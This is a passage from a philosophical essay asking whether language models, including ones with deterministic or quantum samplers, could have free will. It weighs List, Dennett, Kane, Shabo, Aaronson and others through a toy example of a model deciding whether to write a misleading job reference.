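- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

To judge whether a system meets these conditions, List borrows Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. Dennett thinks that if this works well enough, the thing simply is such an agent. List allows a more cautious reading, in which a successful explanation is evidence of agency, just as the success of theories about gravity is evidence of gravity.

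List's defence of the second condition builds on the first. When we explain someone's action by their goals, we assume that they had several options, weighed them against those goals, and chose one. People also tend to ask contrastive questions, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping. List therefore holds that anyone with good reason to explain a system as an agent also has good reason to think that it has alternatives. He thinks deterministic algorithms don't rule this out, because the alternatives exist at the level of the agent.

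This means that a system that meets the first condition will almost automatically meet the second, and nobody has to examine its sampler. An incompatibilist would say that the test leaves out the hard question.

List concludes only that AI systems may have free will, on his "pragmatic" definition, to the extent that the best explanation of their behaviour treats them as agents with alternatives and control. He doesn't say that any particular system qualifies. His test in the 2024 abstract was whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system this way, and in the 2025 abstract he relaxed it to whether there are "good explanatory reasons" to do so. He holds that a system could have free will in this sense without being conscious, but that moral responsibility would require more, including a capacity for moral thought.

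He considers it unsettled whether language models have intentional agency. Critics say that a model which gives inconsistent answers to different users or prompts may have no stable beliefs. In reply, he cites work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who think that having beliefs might help a model predict text and that whether models have them is largely an empirical question. The critics' point is a problem for anyone who takes varying answers as a sign of freedom, because the same variation can count against agency.

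The philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela goes further than List. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined two agents built on language models and found that they met all three conditions for free will that he took from Dennett and List. An agent can meet these conditions even if the complete past determines its every choice, so his finding gives a libertarian no reason to think the agents are free.

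### A seed from Tuesday's clock

Beckers gives a separate reason for leaving the generator out of a description of a language model. He discusses counterfactuals, which are claims about what a model would or might have answered to a different prompt, and doesn't discuss free will. He imagines a model that takes its seed from the clock and answers a prompt on Tuesday. On the literal interpretation, the answer it would most likely have given to another prompt could be entirely different if that prompt had come on Wednesday instead.

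Suppose the clock gives seed 7 on Tuesday and seed 8 on Wednesday. The other prompt asks for a hot drink, and the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to "tea" and 0.4 to "coffee". On the literal interpretation, the model would certainly have produced "tea" on Tuesday and "coffee" on Wednesday. On the idealized interpretation, the probability of "tea" is 0.6 on both days.

Beckers argues that the day and other details of the sampler are irrelevant to what people want to know about the model. An answer that depends on them applies only to one exact implementation. He adds that computer scientists already interpret programs with random steps this way, treating the probabilities as basic and ignoring how a machine produces them. He concludes that the idealized interpretation is the intended one.

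This is a good argument about which description is useful, and it resembles List's case for the agent's level. It doesn't show that anything was undetermined, and Beckers himself says that almost all computers are deterministic machines. It also doesn't show that a model is an agent, because the same idealization works for a program that simulates dice.

His rules for counterfactuals also exclude the case that matters most for free will, in which the prompt stays the same but the answer could have been different. Van Inwagen's rollback thought experiment is about this case. Under these rules, the same prompt would have produced the same answer with probability 1, because the actual run has shown what the model did with that prompt.

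### A slot machine and a video game

The obvious objection to List is that he gets openness by leaving out a variable, the generator state $r$. The sampler's probabilities come from averaging over $r$, and List's alternatives arise from the same omission, so they disappear when $r$ is included in the description.

An electronic slot machine would also have this kind of openness. After the coin goes in and before the reels spin, everything a player can see is compatible with either a win or a loss, but the state of the machine's pseudorandom number generator already determines the outcome. List could hardly deny this, since he notes that, in his model, chance can also arise at higher levels in a deterministic world, as it does in the physics of heat.

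List doesn't discuss slot machines, but his reasoning about thermostats and chess computers also applies to them. He sees no reason to treat a thermostat as an agent, because a mechanical explanation is simpler than saying it "believes" the room is cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating, and is just as good. The same goes for a chess computer, whose moves follow from a rule that takes each position to the next.

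A slot machine fails in the same way, because its random number generator and payout rates explain everything it does. List counts openness towards free will only at the level of description that the best explanation of an agent needs, and he treats agency as a separate condition. A system would be a different case if it were so complex that only explanations in terms of beliefs and goals were practical, as he thinks is often true of people.

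This answer explains why a slot machine isn't free, but not why an agent's openness is any more real than the machine's. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, illustrate this problem with a video game. A player sees two ways the game could continue from the current screen. Several states of the code could have produced that screen, and each leads to only one continuation. If the player learned which state the code was in, she would rightly conclude that there had been no genuine alternative.

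Cyr and Gilley then return to the consequence argument. For the toy model to have answered "coffee", its generator would have had to be in state 8 instead of 7, or to follow a different rule. So List must deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws are fixed. Some compatibilists openly deny one or the other, but Cyr and Gilley find no argument in List's work for denying either.

According to List, the consequence argument mixes levels because it puts facts about physics inside claims about what agents have a choice about. Cyr and Gilley answer that such mixtures make sense. Someone can have a choice about whether there is beer in the fridge, and also about whether there is an electron in a particle collider, if pressing a button would put one there. Cyr and Gilley seem right. If nobody has a choice about the generator's state or what follows from it, it is hard to see how describing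 the system at another level could give someone a choice about the word.

Their further claim, that List's openness reflects only the limits of what we know, is less convincing. Someone who knew that the generator was in state 7 could still agree that the prompt and the weights do not fix the answer by themselves. This relation between the prompt, the weights and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. The dispute is over whether it is the relation that matters for freedom. List thinks it is, because it appears in our best explanations of action, while incompatibilists think freedom depends on everything that was already settled.

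Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, makes a more ambitious objection. He uses a probabilistic model to argue, from assumptions List is committed to, that physical determinism makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise. The drinks example suggests that this conclusion can't follow from List's definition of possibility alone, so the objection must depend on the other assumptions.

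### What the openness gives a libertarian

List's view does not meet the first of the five libertarian requirements, that the complete past and the laws leave more than one outcome possible. *No Easy Compatibilism* reports that he likes to call his position "compatibilist libertarianism", but a libertarian in the usual sense would count it as compatibilism. If the past fixed the toy generator to be in state 7 when the prompt arrives, van Inwagen's rollback would give "tea" every time.

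At the agent's level, the openness comes at the right time, since "tea" and "coffee" both remain possible until the sampler runs. It can also be relevant, because the pick may change what the model recommends, not just its wording. It is more doubtful whether the openness is in the right place. Kane wanted the indeterminism to come from the agent's own conflicting reasons, but the only difference between picking "tea" and picking "coffee" is the state of the generator, which the description of the agent leaves out.

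Openness at the agent's level doesn't provide control either, and List doesn't claim that it does. His test for causal control requires that the agent would not have performed the action without the relevant mental state, and that she would perform it again with the same state in similar circumstances. For example, a committee member who intends to vote "yes" would still raise her arm if her brain state were slightly different. The model's pick of "tea" fails the second requirement, because the same agent state gives "coffee" when the generator is in state 8.

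List considers a related worry that if an agent's state allows several actions, the one she performs is a fluke. He replies that an action can be possible without being rational. Martin Luther could have withdrawn his criticism of the Church, but only standing by it fitted his convictions, so his choice was no accident. List adds that libertarians face the same worry. His reply works for Luther because Luther's reasons clearly favoured one option. It helps less in the drinks example, where "tea" is only slightly more probable and the generator's output determines whether it is selected.

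A model might still pass the test for what it does after the pick. Suppose it writes "I'll recommend tea" and then writes three paragraphs on how to brew it. Suppose also that it would have written about coffee if it had chosen coffee, and that once it had chosen tea, it would have written about tea whatever random numbers came next. Then the written plan makes the difference to those paragraphs, although the generator made the difference to the plan.

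## If genuine chance were built into a model, would the choice be the model's own?

Suppose a collapse theory of quantum mechanics is true, and a company builds a language model whose sampler measures a new photon for every token, after the network computes the probabilities. The complete past and the laws of nature then leave the model's answers open. List's kind of openness does not require this. A libertarian would still ask whether this makes any of the answers the model's own. A thought experiment in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* shows that real chance can make no difference to what someone decides.

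### The answer box

Dennett imagines a box with a Yes button, a No button, a Yes pedal and a No pedal. Once a minute, a randomizer driven by radium decay lights up one of two instructions, "use the buttons" or "use the pedals". A woman at the box answers ten easy questions, such as whether fish swim. She earns a reward for following the instructions and a bonus for getting every answer right.

Even if the woman is a deterministic system and a physicist knows everything about her, the physicist can't predict whether her finger or her foot will move. But anyone who has read the questions and knows that she wants the money can predict all ten answers.

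The radium is outside the woman, and Mele, in a passage quoted in the Information Philosopher's *Free Will*, thinks external indeterminism of this sort doesn't give libertarians what they want. Dennett therefore moves the randomizer inside the person. A shopper who wants tomato soup faces several hundred identical cans, all about equally close. Something undetermined in his nervous system settles which can he reaches for. This saves him time, but Dennett asks what good it is to be free to choose this can if he isn't free to choose between buying it and stealing it. In the same way, chance might affect the path of a murderer's blow when his decision to kill was already determined. Dennett concludes that he has made indeterminism harmless by putting it in "an irrelevant place".

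### One draw in three hundred

Most of the random draws in our model are like the choice between soup cans. Suppose a user asks it to write a job reference for a friend without mentioning that the friend was often late. The model's training to be helpful favours writing the letter, while its training to be honest counts against misleading the employer. Its reply is 300 tokens long.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the filters leave only one candidate at 240 positions. At another 59, they leave two equally probable words with the same meaning, such as "glad" and "happy". At the fortieth position, the choice is between "will" and "won't", with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, and the rest of the reply follows from whichever word the sampler picks.

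There are $2^{60}$ possible replies, or about a billion billion. The device contributes about 60 bits of entropy to the text, of which about one affects whether the user gets the letter and the other 59 affect only the wording.

At the fortieth token, the network gives "will" a probability of 0.52, so the sampler picks "will" if the device's number is below 0.52 and "won't" otherwise. Two runs can have the same prompt, weights, logits and first 39 tokens but produce different words because the device's number is 0.51 in one and 0.53 in the other.

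The operator also affects the odds by choosing the decoding settings. Probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 at a temperature of 1 mean that the two logits differ by only 0.08. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "will" rises to 0.54, and with greedy decoding the model always agrees to write the letter.

In real replies, the line between wording and substance is less clear. Dennett's example is Richard Nixon's resignation in 1974. People could predict that Gerald Ford would be sworn in however Nixon resigned, but someone else's important decision might have depended on whether Nixon mumbled or trembled. Similarly, whether a model writes "often late" or "sometimes late" when summarizing the request could change the probabilities at the fortieth token.

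### Chance before or after deliberation

Dennett would think the fortieth token is a bad place for chance. He calls it "insane" to hope for an indeterministic coin flip after someone has finished deliberating and judged which action is best. If anything in our model resembles deliberation, it is the network's calculation, and the sampler acts only after that calculation is complete. The comparison is quite fair when the network gives "won't" a probability of 0.9 and the device produces "will" anyway, but a little unfair at 0.52 against 0.48, where the network hasn't clearly favoured either option.

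Dennett's own proposal puts the chance earlier, in which considerations occur to a person. A language model can work this way if it writes notes before it answers. Suppose that the friend is applying to drive a school bus, and that chance draws give the notes a probability of 0.47 of mentioning the children who would be left waiting. If they do, the network gives "won't" a probability of 0.98, and if they don't, 0.04. The overall probability of "won't" is then

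$$0.47 \times 0.98 + 0.53 \times 0.04 \approx 0.48$$

These are the same odds as before, so a list of the model's final decisions would look the same in both cases. But now the notes nearly always explain the decision, and the last draw rarely matters.

The physicist Hans Briegel (2011), in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, designed an artificial agent with chance in a similar place. Its memory is a network of "clips", short fragments of past experience. When the agent perceives something, it activates a related clip, which activates a neighbouring one with a certain probability, and so on in a random walk. The walk ends when it reaches a clip with a feature that triggers an action. The agent can also alter and combine clips, so it may act on an episode that never happened. If an action earns a reward, the agent changes the probabilities of the steps that led to that action.

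Briegel accepts that "random action is not the same as free action", and that adding randomness to an ordinary program only turns a slave of a deterministic program into a slave of a random one. He thinks his agent is different because chance varies what it has already learned and lets it try out possibilities before it acts. He calls quantum randomness the "seed for genuine spontaneity", and says that even if human freedom were an illusion, people could in principle build "free robots".

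Chance is useful in this design, but a good pseudorandom generator could serve the same purpose, as Dennett argued about Jones. Briegel concedes that the origin of the noise usually makes no practical difference, but says it matters here for the principle of openness. His account of why the agent's variations are its own relies on memory and simulation, which would work just as well without openness. He doesn't claim to explain human freedom or conscious choice.

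In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) defines an agent as having free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately make another at random. For example, an agent drives when it rains, cycles under grey skies and walks in good weather. On a sunny day it chooses to walk, but a switch may then make it pick at random between driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is. Sanchis says the agent would behave erratically without the predictable step and would be like an accounting program without the random one.

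Sanchis objects that a chess program would satisfy theories like Dennett's, because it generates possible moves and then selects the best. But his own definition is at least as easy to satisfy. A few lines of code could make our model work out the most probable token and then occasionally replace it with a random one. This is the coin flip that Dennett called insane, and it would make the model's decisions fit its reasons less well. Sanchis's definition also isn't libertarian, because he deliberately replaces indeterminism with unpredictability and says that the quality of the random numbers is secondary.

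### The luck objection

Putting the chance earlier makes the decision easier to explain, but whether the notes mention the children is no more up to the model than the number at the fortieth token was. If van Inwagen's supernatural agency replayed the original request 1,000 times from just before that token, the model would agree in about 520 replays and refuse in about 480. The model would be identical beforehand in both groups, so which group the actual reply belongs to seems to be a matter of luck.

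Critics of libertarianism make the same objection about people. *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* challenges libertarians to explain how free choices differ from "overtly randomized outcomes". The objection is harder to answer for our model than for a person, because engineers have openly built a randomizer into it.

Shabo (2018), in *The Two-Stage Luck Objection*, gives a careful version of the argument. He calls an outcome truly random if it meets four conditions:

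- The state of the world just beforehand and the laws of nature allow an alternative.
- Each possible outcome has a definite objective probability between zero and one.
- None of the outcomes would be very unlikely.
- Nothing explains which one occurs, beyond the probabilities and whatever accounts for them.

In Shabo's example, Christine can bet money by switching on a randomizing machine. She stands to gain a lot, but the bet would seriously breach her duty to people who trust her with their interests. Just before she chooses, the probability that she will bet is 0.55. She bets, for selfish reasons. Those reasons explain why the probability was as high as 0.55, but she would have had the same reasons if she had declined. Shabo concludes that her choice is as random as the state the machine goes into.

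Shabo then argues that people aren't responsible for truly random choices. We can blame Christine for her choice only if we could reasonably expect her to guide it by the moral standards that apply to it. We can't expect a random number to comply with a standard, and Shabo thinks the same is true of a truly random choice, even though a person makes it.

Standards can still change the odds. If the company tells our model never to write misleading references, the probability of "will" might fall from 0.52 to 0.05. The instruction would largely guide the model, although it wouldn't explain why the model complied on one occasion and not on another. Shabo's objection is therefore strongest when the odds are nearly even, which is where Kane and Balaguer think freedom begins.

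### Trying to do two things

The philosopher David Wiggins, whom Dennett discusses, pointed out that "random" can mean either "not causally determined" or "pointless". An undetermined choice is random in the first sense by definition, but critics need an argument to show that it is also pointless. Christine's choice isn't pointless, because she has a reason for either option.

McCall and Lowe's *Determinists Have Run Out of Luck* (2008) defends a similar position against the philosopher Neil Levy. In their example, Jane is choosing between Hawaii and Colorado and has reasons for each. Levy objects that her reasons "can take her no further" than the moment before she chooses, so the rest is luck. McCall and Lowe reply that he seems to count a reason as decisive only if it is sufficient to cause the choice, a standard that a libertarian has no reason to accept. But even on a looser standard,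 Jane's reasons for Hawaii don't explain why she chose it when she might have chosen Colorado for equally good reasons.

Kane tries to close this gap with the businesswoman's double effort. Whichever choice she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do. Neil Campbell notes that some critics think this double effort makes her responsible for too much. If people are responsible for what they try to do, she is responsible for trying to abandon the victim even if she stops to help.

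Kane's reply could apply to our model only if something in it counts as trying. The logits probably don't. The network computes a score for "will" and a score for "won't", but a high score for one word doesn't cause it to put more computation into the other. A thermostat comes closer to trying, because it keeps the heating on until the room is warm.

The Gumbel-max rule, which picks the word with the shortest random waiting time, looks more like Kane's picture of two neural networks racing to a threshold than sampling with a single random number does. However, the single-number method gives exactly the same odds without a race. In Kane's picture, each effort produces the noise that hinders the other, whereas the sampler's noise is unrelated to the reasons for either word.

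Writing the notes is a better candidate for trying. Over hundreds of tokens, a model may draft an opening for the letter, raise the problem of misleading the employer, look for an honest compromise, and return to the draft. This process takes time, responds to obstacles, and is undetermined throughout. If it can count as trying at all, our model might be trying both to help the user and to be honest.

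In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that chance cannot make a model's choice its own, because sampling adds "indeterminacy, not authorship". In his view, a model's written reasoning only simulates deliberation, since it comes from the same statistical selection of tokens as the rest of its output. He argues that responsibility requires an agent whose thoughts have meaning for the agent itself and who can regard its actions as its own. He compares a model's outputs to a thermometer's reading, which is about the temperature only to the people who use it. He gives the example of a model that writes that people ought to keep promises and later justifies breaking them, without being able to treat either statement as binding.

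Keshet is right that sampling alone isn't choosing. Since his account of free will doesn't depend on indeterminism, replacing a pseudorandom generator with a quantum device wouldn't change his conclusion. But his description of the mechanism can't show by itself that a model's choices aren't its own. A neuroscientist could describe a person's deliberation entirely as cells sending signals with certain probabilities, and we wouldn't conclude that the person had no reasons. Keshet's case depends on his claim that a model's states mean nothing to the model. Many functionalists, who think mental states are defined by their causal roles, would dispute that claim.

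Balaguer regards a torn decision as already the agent's own act, so his reply to the luck objection doesn't need two efforts. In *Why there are no good arguments for determinism*, he argues that humans have libertarian freedom if and only if some of their torn decisions are undetermined in the right way.

We have assumed that our model is indeterministic, but it is unclear whether it makes torn decisions. Two nearly equal probabilities don't show that it does, since "glad" and "happy" had exactly equal probabilities and that didn't make choosing between them a torn decision. Balaguer's torn decisions involve a person who feels torn, and nobody knows whether a language model feels anything.

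A sampler driven by genuine chance might not provide the right kind of indeterminism. Balaguer requires that nothing outside the agent cause the choice of one option over another. In such a model, a device produces the number that determines the word. He could accept this indeterminism only if the device counted as part of the agent.

### Could the model itself be the cause?

Agent-causal libertarians can reply to Shabo that if Christine herself caused her choice, there is more to say about why it occurred. Shabo sets their view aside in this part of his argument for that reason.

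To say that a model causes its own choices, agent-causal theorists would have to identify what in the model does the causing. O'Connor and Clarke have in mind a person, who persists through changes. A model's weights may run on thousands of machines and in many conversations at once, and one conversation may move between machines. The agent might be the weights, one running copy, or the process that produces a single conversation. None of these is obviously the kind of substance that agent-causal theories require, although a defender who thinks all causation is by substances might accept one of them.

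It is also hard to see where a model could act as a cause. Once the device has produced its number, the sampler's rule determines the word, so the model would have to influence the measurement of the photon. It would also have to account for the order in which the sampler lists the candidates, because a number of 0.40 gives "will" or "won't" depending on which comes first.

Critics of agent causation object that it would be a wild coincidence if people's free choices always matched the probabilities given by physics. A defender can answer that nobody has shown that they do. The defender can't say the same about a model, because engineers can calculate the network's odds and test the device over billions of draws. If the results fit, an agent-causal theorist could still say, as with Clarke's Leo, that the model causes each outcome without changing its probability, but the measurements would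 give no reason to believe this.

### Chance with known odds

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson argues that chance with known odds is the wrong kind of indeterminism for free will. He starts from the argument that every event is either determined or random, so none is free. Like Wiggins, he thinks this overlooks something, but he thinks the missing element is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can assign reliable probabilities.

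He illustrates the difference with a faulty computer program. If the program fails only when its random number generator returns 3456, the programmer can calculate how rarely that will happen. If it fails only when a user types 3456, she can't, since that may be the one number the user cares about.

Aaronson thinks Kane and Balaguer are mistaken to look for freedom in the randomness of quantum measurements. He finds it perverse to say that a radioactive nucleus has free will because we can't predict when it will decay, given that we can calculate the exact odds. He imagines an intelligent robot that gets its random numbers from decaying nuclei. He doubts anyone would seriously say the robot had lost its free will if someone replaced the nuclei with a pseudorandom simulation and changed nothing else.

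By this standard, our model isn't free. Anyone with a copy of the weights can work out the 0.52, and physicists know the odds for the photon because they prepare it in the same state every time. Aaronson suggests looking instead at quantum states left over from the early universe. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics prevents anyone from copying an unknown state to study it. If such states affect human brains, it might be impossible even to give probabilities for what people will do. He presents this as speculation and is sceptical of it himself.

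Odds may also be impossible to work out in practice. *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* (2021) points out that nobody can compute the output probabilities of some quantum systems with only about 100 qubits. A robot controlled by such a processor would be harder to predict than our model, but quantum mechanics would still assign definite probabilities to what it did. The paper also holds that unpredictability isn't enough for free will, since we wouldn't call an agent's choices free if it made them by throwing a die.

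Libertarians needn't accept that known odds rule out freedom. The consequence argument is about what the past and the laws of nature fix, and knowing that a probability is 0.52 doesn't fix the outcome. Unknown odds wouldn't give the model any more control over the fortieth token, and Aaronson doesn't claim they would. He separates the "free" part of free will from the part about a choice being "willed by you", and leaves the second part outside science.

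His robot is a better challenge. Someone who thinks it was free with the nuclei must say it lost its freedom in the swap, even though it thinks and acts just as before. A libertarian can avoid this by saying the robot was never free, because the nuclei were only an accessory to its decisions, but must then explain why noise in a brain is any different.

### Noise in neurons and noise in chips

The comparison between brains and chips is sometimes called a parity argument. If undetermined noise in neurons can help make people free, similar noise in a chip should be able to do the same for a machine. Kane can't easily reply that neurons are special, because he says in *The complex tapestry of free will* (2019) that he wants to explain free will without unusual forms of agency or causation. Chips also have general quantum and thermal noise, which the Information Philosopher says Kane now looks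 to in the brain instead of individual quantum events.

Neurons in a squid release their chemical signals partly at random, but few people would say this gives squid free will. Randomness isn't enough for free will in either neurons or silicon, so a libertarian can accept that silicon is no obstacle and still ask what part the randomness plays in the decision.

In Kane's account, the noise is part of the process of deciding. It comes from the conflict between the businesswoman's motives, so there would be less of it if she cared less about her career. Our model's device produces the same noise whatever the request. The noise has more influence when the options' probabilities are close, but its source doesn't depend on the reasons for either option. An engineer could replace the device with one in another city, or use one device for thousands of conversations.

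But being replaceable can't be the whole difference. With good enough technology, a surgeon might replace the noise at each of the businesswoman's neurons with pseudorandom noise of the same strength. She would behave as before, but Kane would have to say that she had lost the openness her freedom needed. So he could hardly claim that the photon device contributes nothing just because someone could replace it.

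Engineers could also imitate the connection between noise and reasons in Kane's account of the brain. They could run the network on analogue circuits, which represent numbers as currents and are naturally noisy, and make the noise increase when different parts of the network favour different answers. The undetermined events would then occur within the network's evaluation of the request rather than in a separate sampler. If Kane's account is right, it's hard to see why the location of the noise would disqualify such a machine from choosing freely. A libertarian who still denied it freedom would have to argue that it wasn't trying to do anything, or wasn't an agent at all.

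### Chance during training

Kane allows that an inevitable act can be free if self-forming actions helped shape the character behind it. A model's nearest equivalent to character is its weights. If undetermined events during training shaped those weights, even a model that uses greedy decoding might seem to meet Kane's condition.

Keshet states that training doesn't use sampling, which is right for the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Chance enters that stage mainly through the random initial weights and the order of the texts. This chance comes too early to be the model's own choice, just as the chance mixing of genes comes too early to be a child's choice.

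Many models then go through reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that Thinking Machines used with maths problems. The model learns from its own answers, so at this stage the sampler affects what the model becomes.

A simple rule shows how. Let $z$ be the logit of "will" minus the logit of "won't", and let $p$ be the probability of "will". After each answer, the program changes $z$ by

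$$\Delta z = \begin{cases} \eta\, r\,(1-p) & \text{if the model picked "will"} \\ -\eta\, r\, p & \text{if it picked "won't"} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the trainers give a reward of 1 for either answer, though real changes are much smaller. Our model starts with $z = 0.08$ and $p = 0.52$. If the first draw gives "will", $z$ rises to 0.56 and the probability of "will" rises to 0.64. If it gives "won't", $z$ falls to −0.44 and the probability of "will" falls to 0.39.

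Whichever answer the model happens to give becomes more likely next time. After many rounds, the model will usually have a strong tendency either to agree or to refuse, and chance will have determined which. Many real systems subtract the average reward first, which removes this effect when the rewards are equal. Even then, the random draws determine which answers the model tries, and therefore which ones the program can reward.

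This resembles Kane's theory in outline, because undetermined acts produce a settled character that later determines what the model does. So does Briegel's agent, whose rewarded actions change the probabilities in its memory. This arrangement also avoids one objection to the photon device, because the result of each draw becomes part of the weights and stays there even if the source of randomness is later unplugged.

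Kane requires more than undetermined events with lasting effects. His businesswoman shapes her character by choosing for reasons she endorses. In training, the trainers decide what to reward, and the program changes the weights whether or not the model has any view about the result. Parents also reward and punish their children, so outside influence alone doesn't show that the model's choices aren't its own. On Kane's account, the model would already have to be a torn agent when it made at least some of the choices that shaped it. That is most plausible late in training, when the model can write out reasons on both sides, and least plausible near the beginning. Kane faces a similar difficulty with a child's first free efforts.

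Once training ends, a model usually has fewer opportunities for self-formation than a person. If the businesswoman stops to help, she may find it easier to stop next time. When our model refuses to write the reference, the refusal influences the rest of the conversation but normally doesn't change the weights. The next user who asks for a misleading letter will face the same odds of 0.52 to 0.48, unless the company retrains the model on the first conversation.
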